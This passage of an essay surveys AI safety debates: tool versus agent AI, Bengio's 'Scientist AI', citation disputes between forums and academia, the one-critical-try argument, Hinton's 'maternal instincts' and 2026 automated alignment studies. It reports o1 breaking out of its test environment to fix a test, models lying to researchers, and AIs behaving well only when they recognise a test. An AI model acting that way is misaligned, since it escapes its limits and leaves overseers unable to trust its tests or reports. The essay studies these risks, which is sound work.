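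He added what he called a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back, and it concerns only performance. An agent that can behave like a tool may not do so when its owners want it to.

The second argument is weaker than the first as a case against safe tools. A network that decides which part of a photograph to examine is making a choice, but not one aimed at any outcome in the world. AlphaGo acted as an agent only within the game of Go. Collecting new data does require acting in the world, but a tool could propose each of the ten temperature tests and wait for a technician to run it. That would be slower, but this objection repeats the economic argument. Gwern's case is stronger when he denies that there is a sharp boundary between a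 program and its surroundings. Google Maps only gives advice, but so many drivers follow it that the advice changes the traffic it is predicting.

One critic on the forums argued that tools and agents would specialize and needn't compete. In this view, a large model trained to predict fixed data does most of the intellectual work, and a smaller agent uses it. Gwern replied that such models learn to imitate agents because agents wrote the text they are trained on. He had thought the danger of agents arising inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could role-play.

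### The objections of 2023

Several LessWrong readers objected that a short program could turn an AI scientist into an agent, as Auto-GPT had done with ChatGPT. Bengio conceded this in his FAQ that year. He later revised the original essay to use "AI Scientist" only for the network that generates theories. That network trains a second one, which answers questions. He calls the second network the "AI Agent" because someone can ask it how to achieve a goal and feed it sensor readings.

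In the revision, Bengio concedes most of the objection. The safest version of the AI scientist now resembles a theoretical physicist who reads everything but runs no experiments and answers no questions. It is less useful than the system Bengio first described, and anyone who has it can use it to train the other network.

Some readers worried more about people, since a safe tool can still help someone who wants to do harm. One commenter noted that a rogue executive wouldn't have to be very capable itself if it could ask an AI scientist questions. According to the revised essay, a system limited to proposing theories avoids the problem of misuse. That is hard to believe, because a good theory of how viruses spread between people would help someone design one.

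The same commenter asked how enforcers of the ban would recognize an executive that was trying to disguise itself. Someone replied that the executive would first have to research methods of disguise, and that inspectors with tools for reading a network's internals might catch it doing so. They admitted that this wouldn't work on a system built in secret, but hoped that its builders would have less computing power than the defenders, who could then work out its possible disguises first. The first commenter also feared that enforcement would permanently restrict what ordinary people could do with their computers. Another reader thought Bengio's comparison with human cloning was apt but too hopeful, because cloning repels people more than AI does and earns much less money.

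The longest response annotated the essay section by section. Its author thought Bengio had defined away the alignment problem but left a worse one, because his plan would speed up technology and leave every moral decision to people, whose ethics were already inadequate to the technology they had. The author proposed turning ethics into a science and handing it over to AI as well, with humans reporting only what feels good or bad to them, and wrote that the AIs might as well be agents at that point.

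The reply's criticism is reasonable, and Bengio agreed that the politics remained unsolved. But its alternative is worse than Bengio's proposal, because people would have to trust an AI's conclusions about right and wrong and let it act on them. That requires solving the alignment problem, which Bengio was trying to avoid having to do. A commenter on the reply argued in Bengio's defense that a machine going rogue and a person misusing a machine are different problems, and that a proposal that solved the first would be worth promoting even if it did nothing about the second.

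### A tool for the time being

The best defense of Bengio's idea on LessWrong was that people could use AI scientists to work out how to align agents, so a ban on agents would have to last only until they succeeded. Another reader, who wanted AI development to stop at tools, thought tools removed the main excuse for racing ahead because they offered most of the benefits at a fraction of the cost. But this reader also considered the step from tool to agent tiny, doubted that alignment had a political solution even if it had a technical one, and expected most aligned AIs to be aligned with somebody in particular.

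Karnofsky had suggested using tools this way in 2012, and Yudkowsky had answered that if you ask a machine which AI to build, you need a way to know its answer is right. This is a serious problem if the answer is a complete design for a superintelligent agent, but less serious for smaller questions whose answers people can check, such as whether a proof has a gap or which experiment would distinguish two explanations of a model's behavior. A temporary tool would be most useful if alignment could be broken into many such questions, and nobody in the 2023 discussion showed whether it could. By April 2025 Bengio himself was presenting non-agents partly as monitors for other companies' agents and as a first step toward safe agents.

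### Agents on sale

A forum post from April 2023, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, compared Karnofsky's forecast that advanced AI would be a tool by default with the replies from Yudkowsky and Gwern. Karnofsky's forecast looked fairly good at the time, because the most impressive systems were chatbots that produced text for people to use or ignore, which their makers had built mainly by training networks to predict text.

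The market has since moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. Fortune (2026) reported that Bengio had told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that companies were investing heavily in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck." He called the pressure to automate work irresistible. OpenAI released two agents to paying subscribers in 2025: Operator, which carries out tasks in a web browser, and ChatGPT agent. Bengio said he had expected agents to become more capable, and worried that they would become less predictable as they grew more autonomous.

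Companies' investment in agents supports the economic argument, though it doesn't show how much people let the agents do or that tools are disappearing. Drexler argued in a 2019 report that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agents, and specialized tools may still be doing much of the work. But Karnofsky expected developers to build AI that would display a plan without carrying it out, and companies now sell agents that do carry out plans.

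The evidence for Gwern's other claim, that agents think better, is less direct. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This suggests training a model to solve hard problems can produce initiative nobody asked for, but it doesn't show that solving them requires initiative. Bengio's proposal needs only a system that can solve them without it.

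Commercial success makes a ban on executives harder to adopt, though it doesn't show that a ban would fail, since governments do keep profitable products off the market. In May 2023 Bengio asked governments to forbid something hardly anyone owned, but a ban broad enough to cover the agents now on sale would take them away from paying customers.

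## Disputes over credit, citation and reinvention

Some readers who recognized Karnofsky's idea of AI as a tool in Bengio's "AI scientists" thought Bengio should have cited the older debate. Such disputes tend to mix three complaints: that the newly concerned scientists came late and didn't acknowledge the people who had warned before them, that academic papers leave out ideas first published on forums, and that these scientists present old ideas as new. Each complaint needs its own evidence, since a paper could cite every relevant forum post and still repeat a mistake already identified in those posts.

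### Who warned first

In May 2023, a LessWrong commenter credited Krueger with helping to change Bengio's mind. In a later forum argument over whether MIRI deserved donations, another commenter said anyone paying attention between 2005 and 2015 could have seen that extinction from AI was a serious risk, while most experts thought superintelligence was too far off to care about. The commenter's opponent replied that someone could accept the risk and still doubt that Yudkowsky understood deep learning, the method behind modern AI.

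The opponent's distinction is useful. The argument about instrumental goals doesn't depend on how engineers build a system, so people could get it right in 2005 without knowing anything about deep learning. But whether a particular way of training a network is safe does depend on those details, and recognizing the danger early doesn't give anyone special authority on that question.

Hinton and Bengio have admitted that they were late. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that a few people had believed AI could become smarter than humans, but that he, like most, had thought it was way off. Bengio told the BBC the same month that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realized how fast AI would advance. Hinton's mistake was mostly about timing, since he already doubted in 2015 that people could control something more intelligent than themselves. Bengio had heard the arguments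 and approved of some of them, but had not acted on them. Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) named Bengio and Russell among the influential researchers who supported work on AI safety, but added that such support was often only verbal.

The scientists who became concerned later have a mixed record of acknowledging the early warners. In 2014, Russell and Hawking named MIRI as one of four institutes doing serious work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the plan for "Scientist AI", credits Bostrom and the physicist Steve Omohundro with the argument about instrumental goals. Its reference list includes Yudkowsky once, for a 2002 web page about an experiment in which he played an AI trying to talk a person into releasing it. The follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*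 (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), doesn't mention him at all. This is very little credit for someone who had been arguing about the control of superintelligence for over 20 years. But the veterans weren't first either. The 2025 list also includes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1966, 34 years before MIRI existed.

### What Bengio's papers cite

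Forum writers worried about losing credit well before Bengio took up their subject. In August 2022, a LessWrong post suggested that someone might add a little to a forum post and then claim the whole idea, because forum posts might not count as publications. Readers can check whether something like this happened by looking at the reference lists of Bengio's two papers.

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
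|---|---|---|
| Works cited | 216 | 60 |
| By MIRI researchers | 2 | 2 |
| By researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute | 4 | 2 |
| By other forum authors | 4 | 2 |
| Pages on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | 0 | 0 |

The veterans make up about 5 percent of the first list and 10 percent of the second. These are minimum figures because they include only the clearest cases. Counting everyone in the lists who has ever posted on the forums would at least double the 2025 figure.

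The papers do cite longtime safety researchers on the relevant subject. The 2025 reference list includes *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, on controlling an AI that only answers questions, and *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. Both lists include the 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. The 2026 list adds a proof by Alexander Turner and others that optimal behavior tends to involve seeking power.

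The narrower complaint, that the papers omit what people wrote on the forums themselves, is correct. Neither reference list includes Karnofsky's 2012 post, Yudkowsky's reply, Gwern's essay or anything by Drexler, though these are among the most direct arguments anyone had made about whether a tool would remain a tool. Informality can't be the reason, because the 2025 list includes newspaper articles, company web pages, blog posts by the head of Anthropic and a former OpenAI employee, an old post from Christiano's personal blog, and a link to the report on latent knowledge as a Google document.

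Academic form does seem to help a work get cited, however. Of the ten works by veterans in the 2025 list, eight are papers, reports or books, and several of those had also circulated on the forums. An idea had a better chance of reaching Bengio's bibliography if its author had written it up at length under a real name, although the lists can't show whether the other posts were rejected or never read.

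The 2026 paper's failure to cite Armstrong and O'Rorke is harder to excuse. They had proposed scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer, so that it gains nothing from its answer's effects. This is close to the paper's central requirement, that training must never reward a predictor for what its answers cause. The paper says it took inspiration from "counter-factual disconnection," which it credits to James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy. Six of its authors had also written the 2025 paper, which does cite Armstrong and O'Rorke, so they had at least come across the work.

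### Old ideas presented as new

One commenter wrote that Bengio's position in May 2023 was the one Karnofsky had held ten years earlier. The commenter was right about the main idea, since both men wanted systems that inform people and let them do the acting. Bengio also described how to train such a system, which Karnofsky had not done.

Since 2012, forum users had been discussing how people turn tools into agents. If Bengio had started from that debate rather than repeating it, he could have designed his first version to avoid the problem instead of conceding it afterward.

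In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues briefly distinguish their approach from earlier research on oracles. That research, they write, tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they want to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Their approach does differ from putting a dangerous machine in a box, but it differs little from Karnofsky's proposed tool, which was supposed to have no goals that needed containing.

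A second case came in 2024, when Bengio proposed an AI that would consider many hypotheses about what counts as harm and avoid any action expected to cause harm under even one plausible hypothesis. A former member of Russell's center at Berkeley replied on LessWrong that this was "not a new approach," listed only the center's own earlier work, and recommended a summary of its thinking from about 2018. A good example of the center's work is *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, in which a robot treats its written objective as evidence about what its designers wanted and avoids actions that look bad under some possible readings of it. Another reader noted that the report on latent knowledge had already suggested a similar comparison of several models.

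Bengio had publicly praised Russell's use of uncertainty in the 2019 Facebook debate, so "reinvention" isn't quite the right word. He was developing an idea he had heard from its best-known advocate. The 2025 paper cites several works from Russell's group, though not *Inverse Reward Design*. The former member's point about earlier results was more useful than the one about priority. By the time they left in 2021, simpler methods, such as asking one very capable model for its uncertainty or averaging about four models, seemed to outperform more elaborate ones. Bengio might still do better, but anyone restarting the project would want to know about those results.

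### The academic complaint

Academics can make the same accusations against the forums. A LessWrong commenter had heard from academics who work on AI safety that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are an echo chamber no one else reads. The commenter thought forum users wanted academics to post summaries of their papers, while academics wanted forum users to write papers instead of posts. Another forum user warned that people who feel they are making progress may unknowingly be doing work that reviewers would quickly reject as a duplicate of existing research.

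A small example comes from the comments on *TAI safety bibliographic database*, an early attempt to index research on the safety of very powerful AI. One commenter asked why the index included a paper he had co-written on verifying neural networks but left out closely related work from Zico Kolter's group. Another observed that the index was biased toward safety organizations. The veterans complained that their own work went uncited, but here the complaint was that a safety index overlooked the work of others.

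Leech went further and argued that academics who had never heard of alignment might be contributing as much to it as the whole safety community. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and multiplied this by the fraction of their work that was relevant:

R = C × O × L + S × L

Here *C* is the share of academic AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and *O* is the part of that research that also helps with short-term safety. *S* is the share that aims directly at short-term safety, and *L* is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with controlling far more advanced AI. Leech then assumed that academic work was 80 percent less effective than work aimed at the problem.

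If *C* is 90 percent, *O* 5 percent, *S* 2 percent and *L* 10 percent, then *R* is 0.65 percent. Out of 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 585 people, or 117 after the discount, slightly more than the roughly 110 researchers listed for 2019 in a survey of the safety literature. If *L* is 1 percent instead, the discounted figure falls to about 12. Both terms contain *L*, so the result is proportional to it, and nobody has measured *L*.

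The first commenter rejected Leech's estimate because he thought that alignment needed focused attention and that people working on other problems would rarely help with its core. He gave Leech about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right and credited the safety community with about 70 percent of the value produced so far. He also noted that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and he named two from the safety community in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech replied that he had listed only the ones he happened to come across.

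Leech's list still shows that the forums didn't develop their ideas alone. It begins with Hutter's AIXI, which Karnofsky and Yudkowsky used in their 2012 argument about tools. Three years before Hinton and Bengio went public with their concerns, Leech also predicted that academia would do more safety research and might eventually far exceed the veterans' efforts.

### For and against publishing on forums

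The best argument for the forums is their speed. One commenter on *Publish or perish*, a post urging alignment researchers to publish papers, had just moved from neuroscience to LessWrong and called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown." The commenter added that reviewers discuss a journal article in private, whereas readers discuss a post in public, where everyone can learn from the analysis. In the Bengio threads, readers pointed out the resemblance to tool AI almost as soon as the 2023 essay appeared on LessWrong, while an academic reply might have taken a year.

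The editors of the new Alignment Journal complain, however, that only the most popular posts get deep expert review, and that academic institutions give experts no credit for these reviews. *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that writing papers also forces authors to be concrete, which is easier to avoid in forum posts. Authors can also revise a post after people have cited it. This applies to Bengio too, who changed the meaning of "AI scientist" in his own essay after publishing it.

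A post also has to reach people who don't already read the forum. A research consultant who used to summarize evidence for governments and companies said the summaries almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar and similar databases didn't index. When professors were becoming interested in the field, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023) similarly said that academics mostly read papers that are at least on arXiv, a website where scientists share papers without waiting for peer review.

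A LessWrong post of August 2022 recommended putting suitable forum posts on arXiv. It said this would make them easier to find and cite, and would often take less than an hour. Hendrycks agreed that the best material should go on arXiv, but thought that work that had taken less than 300 hours probably shouldn't.

The replies suggest that an hour was optimistic. One author spent perhaps 20 hours writing a conceptual post and logged another 89 turning it into a paper, with a colleague putting in 20 to 60 hours as well. Some of that time went into better figures and citations, and some into adjusting margins. Another researcher submitted an analysis of how a small neural network learns, and the site's moderators rejected it. They then rejected a properly typeset version without giving a reason. But the effort could bring citations. A paper on how measures fail once people start optimizing for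 them, which had begun as a forum post by a MIRI researcher, had already collected 57.

A skeptic in the discussion doubted that any of this mattered except for status, because a web search for an AI safety topic brings up the forums first. That is true for someone who knows the forums' terms, but a scientist who searches for "calibration" or "verification" may never find a post that discusses the same thing under another name.

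### Joining the two literatures

Some veterans have dealt with the problem by writing papers with the newly concerned scientists. The forum contributor David Dalrymple was first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and Bengio, Russell and Omohundro were among his co-authors. Sören Mindermann, who helped write Bengio's 2025 paper, had earlier written a paper on alignment and deep learning with Richard Ngo, a longtime forum author. Four of the 2026 paper's 16 authors work at Arb Research, a firm that Leech co-founded, and one of them had commented on a draft of his 2020 post. The paper also thanks Leech.

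These collaborations make ignorance a less likely explanation for the missing citations. People who knew the forums well helped with both papers, but neither paper cites a forum page. Perhaps they expected academic readers to take such references less seriously, or perhaps nobody thought a 14-year-old post was worth citing.

In March 2026, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel began a more ambitious attempt with *An alignment journal coming soon*, which announced a peer-reviewed journal. They wanted to publish theoretical work that needs more careful assessment than a blog post gets but is a poor fit for machine learning conferences because it doesn't improve benchmark scores. Their advisers include Hutter and two safety researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Victoria Krakovna. The Alignment Journal later began inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

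The journal intends to pay its reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one proposed schedule, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, double for excellent work, and $100 for each week saved before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper that arrives a week early would earn $600. In a trial at a 2025 conference that paid smaller, fixed amounts, reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to continue the discussion.

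For another $300, one reviewer will write a public summary of each accepted paper, covering its weaknesses and its relationship to earlier work. This feature is the most relevant to the disputes over credit. A reviewer who knew the forums could have explained in two sentences how Bengio's proposal resembled Karnofsky's and how it differed, and readers would have seen this alongside the paper.

The editors first have to persuade academics that the journal is for them. One reader thought the announcement was addressed to LessWrong and cited phrases including "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact." MacKinlay and Riedel's side replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language.

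Much of the older forum writing may not fit in the journal anyway. When a commenter asked whether it would accept very speculative philosophy, the reply was that publishing work judged by less objective standards is risky for a new technical journal, and that even a slight reputation for lacking rigor could hurt it early on. The 2012 exchange between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, with its analogies to Google Maps and its best points scattered through the comments, would have trouble being accepted.

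## Whether alignment is an ordinary unsolved research problem

Peer review can improve alignment research only if reviewers can recognize a good answer. Hinton, Bengio and Russell have mostly assumed that experts can do this, and have asked for more money and more researchers, as any neglected field would need. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is a different kind of problem, because nobody can safely test a solution under the conditions that matter most, and the field couldn't pick out a real solution if someone proposed one.

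### A third of the budget

The scientists set out their position in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which the journal Science published the next year. Its 25 authors include Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. If spending was in the same range, they were asking for 11 to 33 times as much.

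They thought breakthroughs were needed to stop capable systems from passing tests with false but convincing output, to make them behave predictably in new situations, and to learn how large networks work inside. Other projects, such as finding out whether a model can hack or manipulate people, would help governments set rules. The list also includes reducing bias, so an unspecified share of the money would go to problems that have little to do with losing control of AI.

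Bengio and colleagues wrote that training bigger models wouldn't solve these problems, that "leaps of progress may be needed," and that they didn't know whether technical work could succeed in time. They also warned that an advanced AI might behave differently when people test it. The veterans would agree with all of this. But Bengio and colleagues reasoned that more research might reduce the risk, because few people had worked on the problems. Christiano had argued similarly when he wrote that nobody knows how hard alignment is.

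They also wanted developers to show that their systems were safe, instead of leaving regulators to show that they were unsafe. A developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that its system will stay within acceptable limits, as companies in aviation and medical devices do. Governments would employ experts to examine it, and the plan works only if those experts can recognize a safety case that is persuasive but unsound.

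### One critical try

Yudkowsky argued in June 2022 that the usual kind of research wouldn't be enough, and he posted a list of his reasons. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is an edited version of that list. It adds that even researchers who warn of extinction often don't understand many of the reasons.

His main reason is that people will have only one critical try. They can run weak AIs and learn from their failures, but at some point someone will run the first AI able to kill everyone. If that AI has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Researchers who could make 20 independent attempts at alignment, each with a 10 percent chance of working, would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With only one attempt, they would have a 10 percent chance.

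Yudkowsky thinks people would solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries, and that with a textbook from 100 years in the future they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of what the textbook might contain is a simple change that made neural networks much easier to train. For decades, most networks used a complicated function at each artificial neuron, until researchers found that max(*x*, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero, works much better. He expects the first critical try to rely on ideas as fragile as the older function. He also expects a deadline, because he thinks five other developers will be able to build such an AI within two years of the first.

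In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares share Bengio's view that training leaves engineers unsure of an AI's goals. They compare alignment with building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems. Engineers can't reach a probe to repair it after launch, a reactor can go out of control faster than its operators can react, and a computer system has to withstand intelligent attackers who look for whatever its designers forgot. The book argues that superhuman AI would combine these difficulties. People have become fairly good at building probes, reactors and secure computers, but they learned partly from the ones that failed.

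### From safe tests to dangerous conditions

Yudkowsky doubts that tests on weaker systems predict how stronger ones will behave. If they did, having only one try would matter less. Developers have to train an AI where its mistakes are harmless, then rely on what it learned when mistakes can do harm. Suppose an office manager wants to know whether an AI translation assistant would misuse the company's bank account, and gives it a fake account first. A dishonest assistant that recognizes the test would leave the money alone, just as an honest one would.

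Soares (2023), in *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, compares this to making a man the mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. The townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behavior reveals little about what he would do with an army. Soares accepts that a good enough theory of how the AI thinks could connect the two situations. But people would be relying on a new theory in untested conditions, where even excellent theories can fail. Newton's mechanics predicted nearly everything astronomers could see, but would misdirect a spacecraft traveling close to the speed of light.

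Yudkowsky also tries to estimate how many problems will stay hidden until late. One problem he expects is that an AI will deliberately look better aligned than it is. If people know nothing about when this will appear relative to the other problems, their best guess is that it will appear about midway, with half of the others appearing only after AIs have begun to deceive. This estimate is weak because it assumes no knowledge of the order. Models have since lied to researchers while still too weak to do great harm, as in the Apollo Research test that Bengio described. That lets people study deception early, but on Yudkowsky's reasoning it also means that more than half of the problems are still to come.

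He concedes that researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. For this to be enough, they would have to foresee every lethal problem, reproduce it in a weak system, and find a fix that still works in a much stronger one.

### Recognizing a solution

Soares's essay also describes a difficulty for funders and regulators. He imagines that governments have halted AI development and must decide which companies may continue. One company points out that its AI rarely says anything offensive. Another has tests showing that its AI can't deceive people yet, and a third plans to have many AIs work on alignment. Soares expects that officials won't be able to judge between them. The right answer may be that nobody understands these systems well enough to continue, but no company has a reason to admit that.

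Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about researchers. He thinks that the field attracts people who choose problems they can appear to succeed at, and that a billion dollars of funding "would produce mostly noise." If he is right, spending a third of AI budgets on safety could even do harm, by surrounding a few useful results with many convincing but useless ones.

Soares has another reason to doubt that money would help. He argues that people need to understand how an AI works to aim it properly, and that they will find ways to make it more capable well before they learn how to align it. More safety research might therefore bring dangerous systems closer. He concludes that people should stop AI development altogether instead of pausing to do more research.

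Commenters on Soares's essay disputed this link between understanding and capability. One pointed out that engineers would need to know a network's algorithms in detail to rebuild it as an efficient machine, but might need only a theory of its large-scale behavior to make it generalize safely. Another saw no barrier to getting safe behavior through "ordinary engineering," citing KataGo, a program that beats him at Go but doesn't resist being switched off. A reader replied that calculators don't resist being switched off either, but that nobody has yet seen an AI that is a more powerful optimizer than humans or large organizations, so there is no example of one that accepts correction.

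A commenter who sympathized with the critics said that Soares and Yudkowsky had never made their arguments rigorously. This is fair, especially about Yudkowsky's claim about the billion dollars. That claim is hard to test, because he can dismiss any example of progress as noise that the field has mistaken for progress. The weaker claim, that money will go to work that looks successful, is much easier to believe, and it is true of many fields that make progress anyway. Most of those fields, however, eventually find out which results were wrong, because a bridge falls down or a drug doesn't cure anyone.

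### Veterans who expect experiments to help

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that people must align the first dangerous AI on the first try. But he argued that they can learn beforehand by studying small versions of alignment failures and seeing which fixes work, much as researchers do in other fields. He thought the lack of a second chance made the institutional problem far harder but had a smaller effect on the scientific one, since nothing forces a company to solve alignment before building the AI.

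This is the best reply to the one-try argument. There is still only one critical try, but its chance of success may be higher than 10 percent. If earlier experiments raise that chance to 80 percent, the try is still frightening, but research will have achieved a great deal. Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn from weaker systems, but he and Christiano disagree about how much of what they learn will still apply on the critical try.

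Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI in 2012, holds a view closer to Christiano's. In *Success without dignity*, he considers an AI trained first on text and then with rewards based on human judgments. He says danger is likely by default but not assured, and that much depends on how accurate the judgments are. Companies have commercial reasons to prevent training from rewarding answers that merely fool the judges. Karnofsky thinks they might succeed with fairly moderate investments, for example in splitting tasks into smaller parts or having AIs supervise one another.

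Joe Carlsmith, whose 2022 report on power-seeking AI was discussed earlier, addresses how to carry good behavior over from safe conditions to dangerous ones in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Developers would get an AI to follow instructions in situations where mistakes are harmless, and make sure it wasn't pretending. They would then study how its behavior carries over between harmless situations until they could predict what it would do in a dangerous one. After that, they would only have to give it good instructions. Carlsmith presents this as a way to divide up the problem, not a solution. Every step but the last needs significant scientific progress, which he hopes AI researchers will speed up.

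His plan is useful because it identifies something people can measure now, which is how well predictions made on one set of harmless situations hold up on another. People can't observe how an AI behaves when it could seize power, so good results wouldn't prove that the final step is safe, but bad results would be a strong reason not to take it.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that companies should give their AIs maternal instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He expects any intelligent agent to pursue the usual instrumental goals, and the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He also thinks most AI mothers would keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they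 wouldn't want people to die.

That last step holds for an agent that already cares about people, because it can foresee that it would stop protecting them if it stopped caring, and so has a reason to stay as it is. But an agent with a slightly wrong version of the instinct has the same reason to keep the wrong version. Developers would need to get the instinct right before the AI could protect it, so they would still have only one critical try.

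Caring for someone is also different from obeying them. A mother takes scissors away from a toddler even if the toddler objects. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky distinguishes an AI that wants exactly what people would want, and can safely ignore their objections, from an AI that has other goals but lets people correct it. Hinton's motherly AI is closer to the first kind, which Yudkowsky thinks is too complicated to get right on the first try. He thinks the second kind goes against the way capable agents reason.

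LessWrong readers mostly objected that Hinton had named a motive, maternal instinct, without saying how to produce it in an AI. One thought he had stopped his reasoning a step too early, but would feel much better about humanity's prospects if anyone knew how to do what he suggested. Another joked that in some other world, leading Confucian scholars are debating how to give their AI filial piety. A mother of two wrote that exhaustion sometimes overrides her own instinct, and that some mothers use care as a means of control. A reader playing devil's advocate replied that cats have done very well by exploiting the maternal instincts of humans, who are far more intelligent.

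Cats and babies, though, rely on an instinct that evolution had already built into the mothers. Hinton's analogy shows that a more intelligent being can serve a less intelligent one, which some people doubt, but it leaves out the work of creating that instinct, which AI developers would have to do.

LeCun endorsed Hinton's idea of giving AI maternal instincts, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He called it a simplified version of his own plan to build AIs that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within built-in limits, the two most important being submission to humans and empathy. The two men agreed only in part, since Hinton had argued in the same speech that keeping machines subservient won't work, as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reported.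 LeCun's plan would also require someone to write an objective that captures empathy, the kind of task that he and Russell had argued over in 2019.

Hinton doesn't claim to have solved the problem. When he repeated the proposal in Toronto in spring 2026, he called it "the best I can do here, so far," according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. He also said that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and he optimistically put the risk of extinction at less than 15 percent.

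### How a brain produces care

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, had been studying how to produce such an instinct before Hinton proposed one. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he suggests reverse-engineering the innate reactions in the hypothalamus and brainstem that contribute to human social behavior. Programmers might then adapt some of them for AIs that learn the way brains do.

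The main difficulty is that a brain learns nearly all its concepts from experience, and the genes can't specify in advance how it will store them. Suppose a mother realizes from a text message that her son is unhappy. A pattern of activity somewhere in her cortex represents this fact, but nothing labels that pattern "my child is unhappy," and another person's brain would represent it differently. Yet the pattern triggers an innate reaction. A programmer who wants an AI to care about people must likewise connect a reward written in advance to concepts the AI will form later.

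Byrnes thinks human kindness depends largely on two innate rewards. The first makes it pleasant when other people feel good and unpleasant when they suffer. He expects that this reward alone would produce an AI that ruthlessly maximizes pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. The second makes it pleasant to have other people's approval, and over time leads people to take pride in honesty and following norms. Byrnes hopes the second would restrain the first, but he hasn't worked out how strong each should be. He also worries about which beings would trigger the rewards. The AI may ignore people if its sense of who counts is too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it is too broad.

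After years of this work, Byrnes says he has a plan that might work, which he considers better than having no plan. He still thinks people would probably die out if someone built brain-like AI. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have barely explored which signals should drive learning. Hinton's idea therefore looks like a real research program that more money could help. The program still seems to be at an early stage, and its results may not apply to language models, which learn very differently from brains.

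### Why each side thinks the other is wrong

Byrnes is unusual in thinking that both sides are mostly right. He agreed with about 90 percent of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), he also defends the researchers who work on language models and find the book unconvincing.

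Byrnes thinks people who reason carefully about superintelligence have good grounds to expect it to be ruthless unless someone finds a new technical idea. He thinks people who study today's language models closely have equally good grounds to say that existing methods are adequate for those models and may remain so. In his account, each group is confident of its conclusion and infers that the other must have made a mistake. He accepts both conclusions because he believes that language models will never become superintelligent and that some other kind of AI will.

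This explains why the two groups talk past each other, but his reconciliation of their views depends on a forecast about technology. If language models become superintelligent, or if their successors develop gradually from them, at least one of the two conclusions is wrong. Companies already use language models to do alignment research, which makes it harder to treat them as irrelevant to later AI systems.

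Byrnes's criticisms of each side don't depend on the forecast. He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat the misbehavior of current models as evidence that alignment is completely unsolved. Those models are kind and obedient in some situations and strange or defiant in others, which shows that severe misalignment could happen later, but not that it will. He argues that the language-model researchers underestimate what further training will do. Models get much of their decency from imitating human writing. To discover new knowledge without human examples, they will need some signal of when they are right, and that signal will act as an objective. He expects that enough training toward this objective will remove the decency.

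### Two tests in August 2026

Researchers connected with Anthropic published two studies in August 2026 that bear on these arguments. In one, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the company's AI model Claude ten known problems to fix in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and used the scores to improve it.

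Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If a model scored 40 out of 100 before training and 91 after, the method closed 51 of the missing 60 points, or 85 percent. Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. The paper says the best methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had practiced on.

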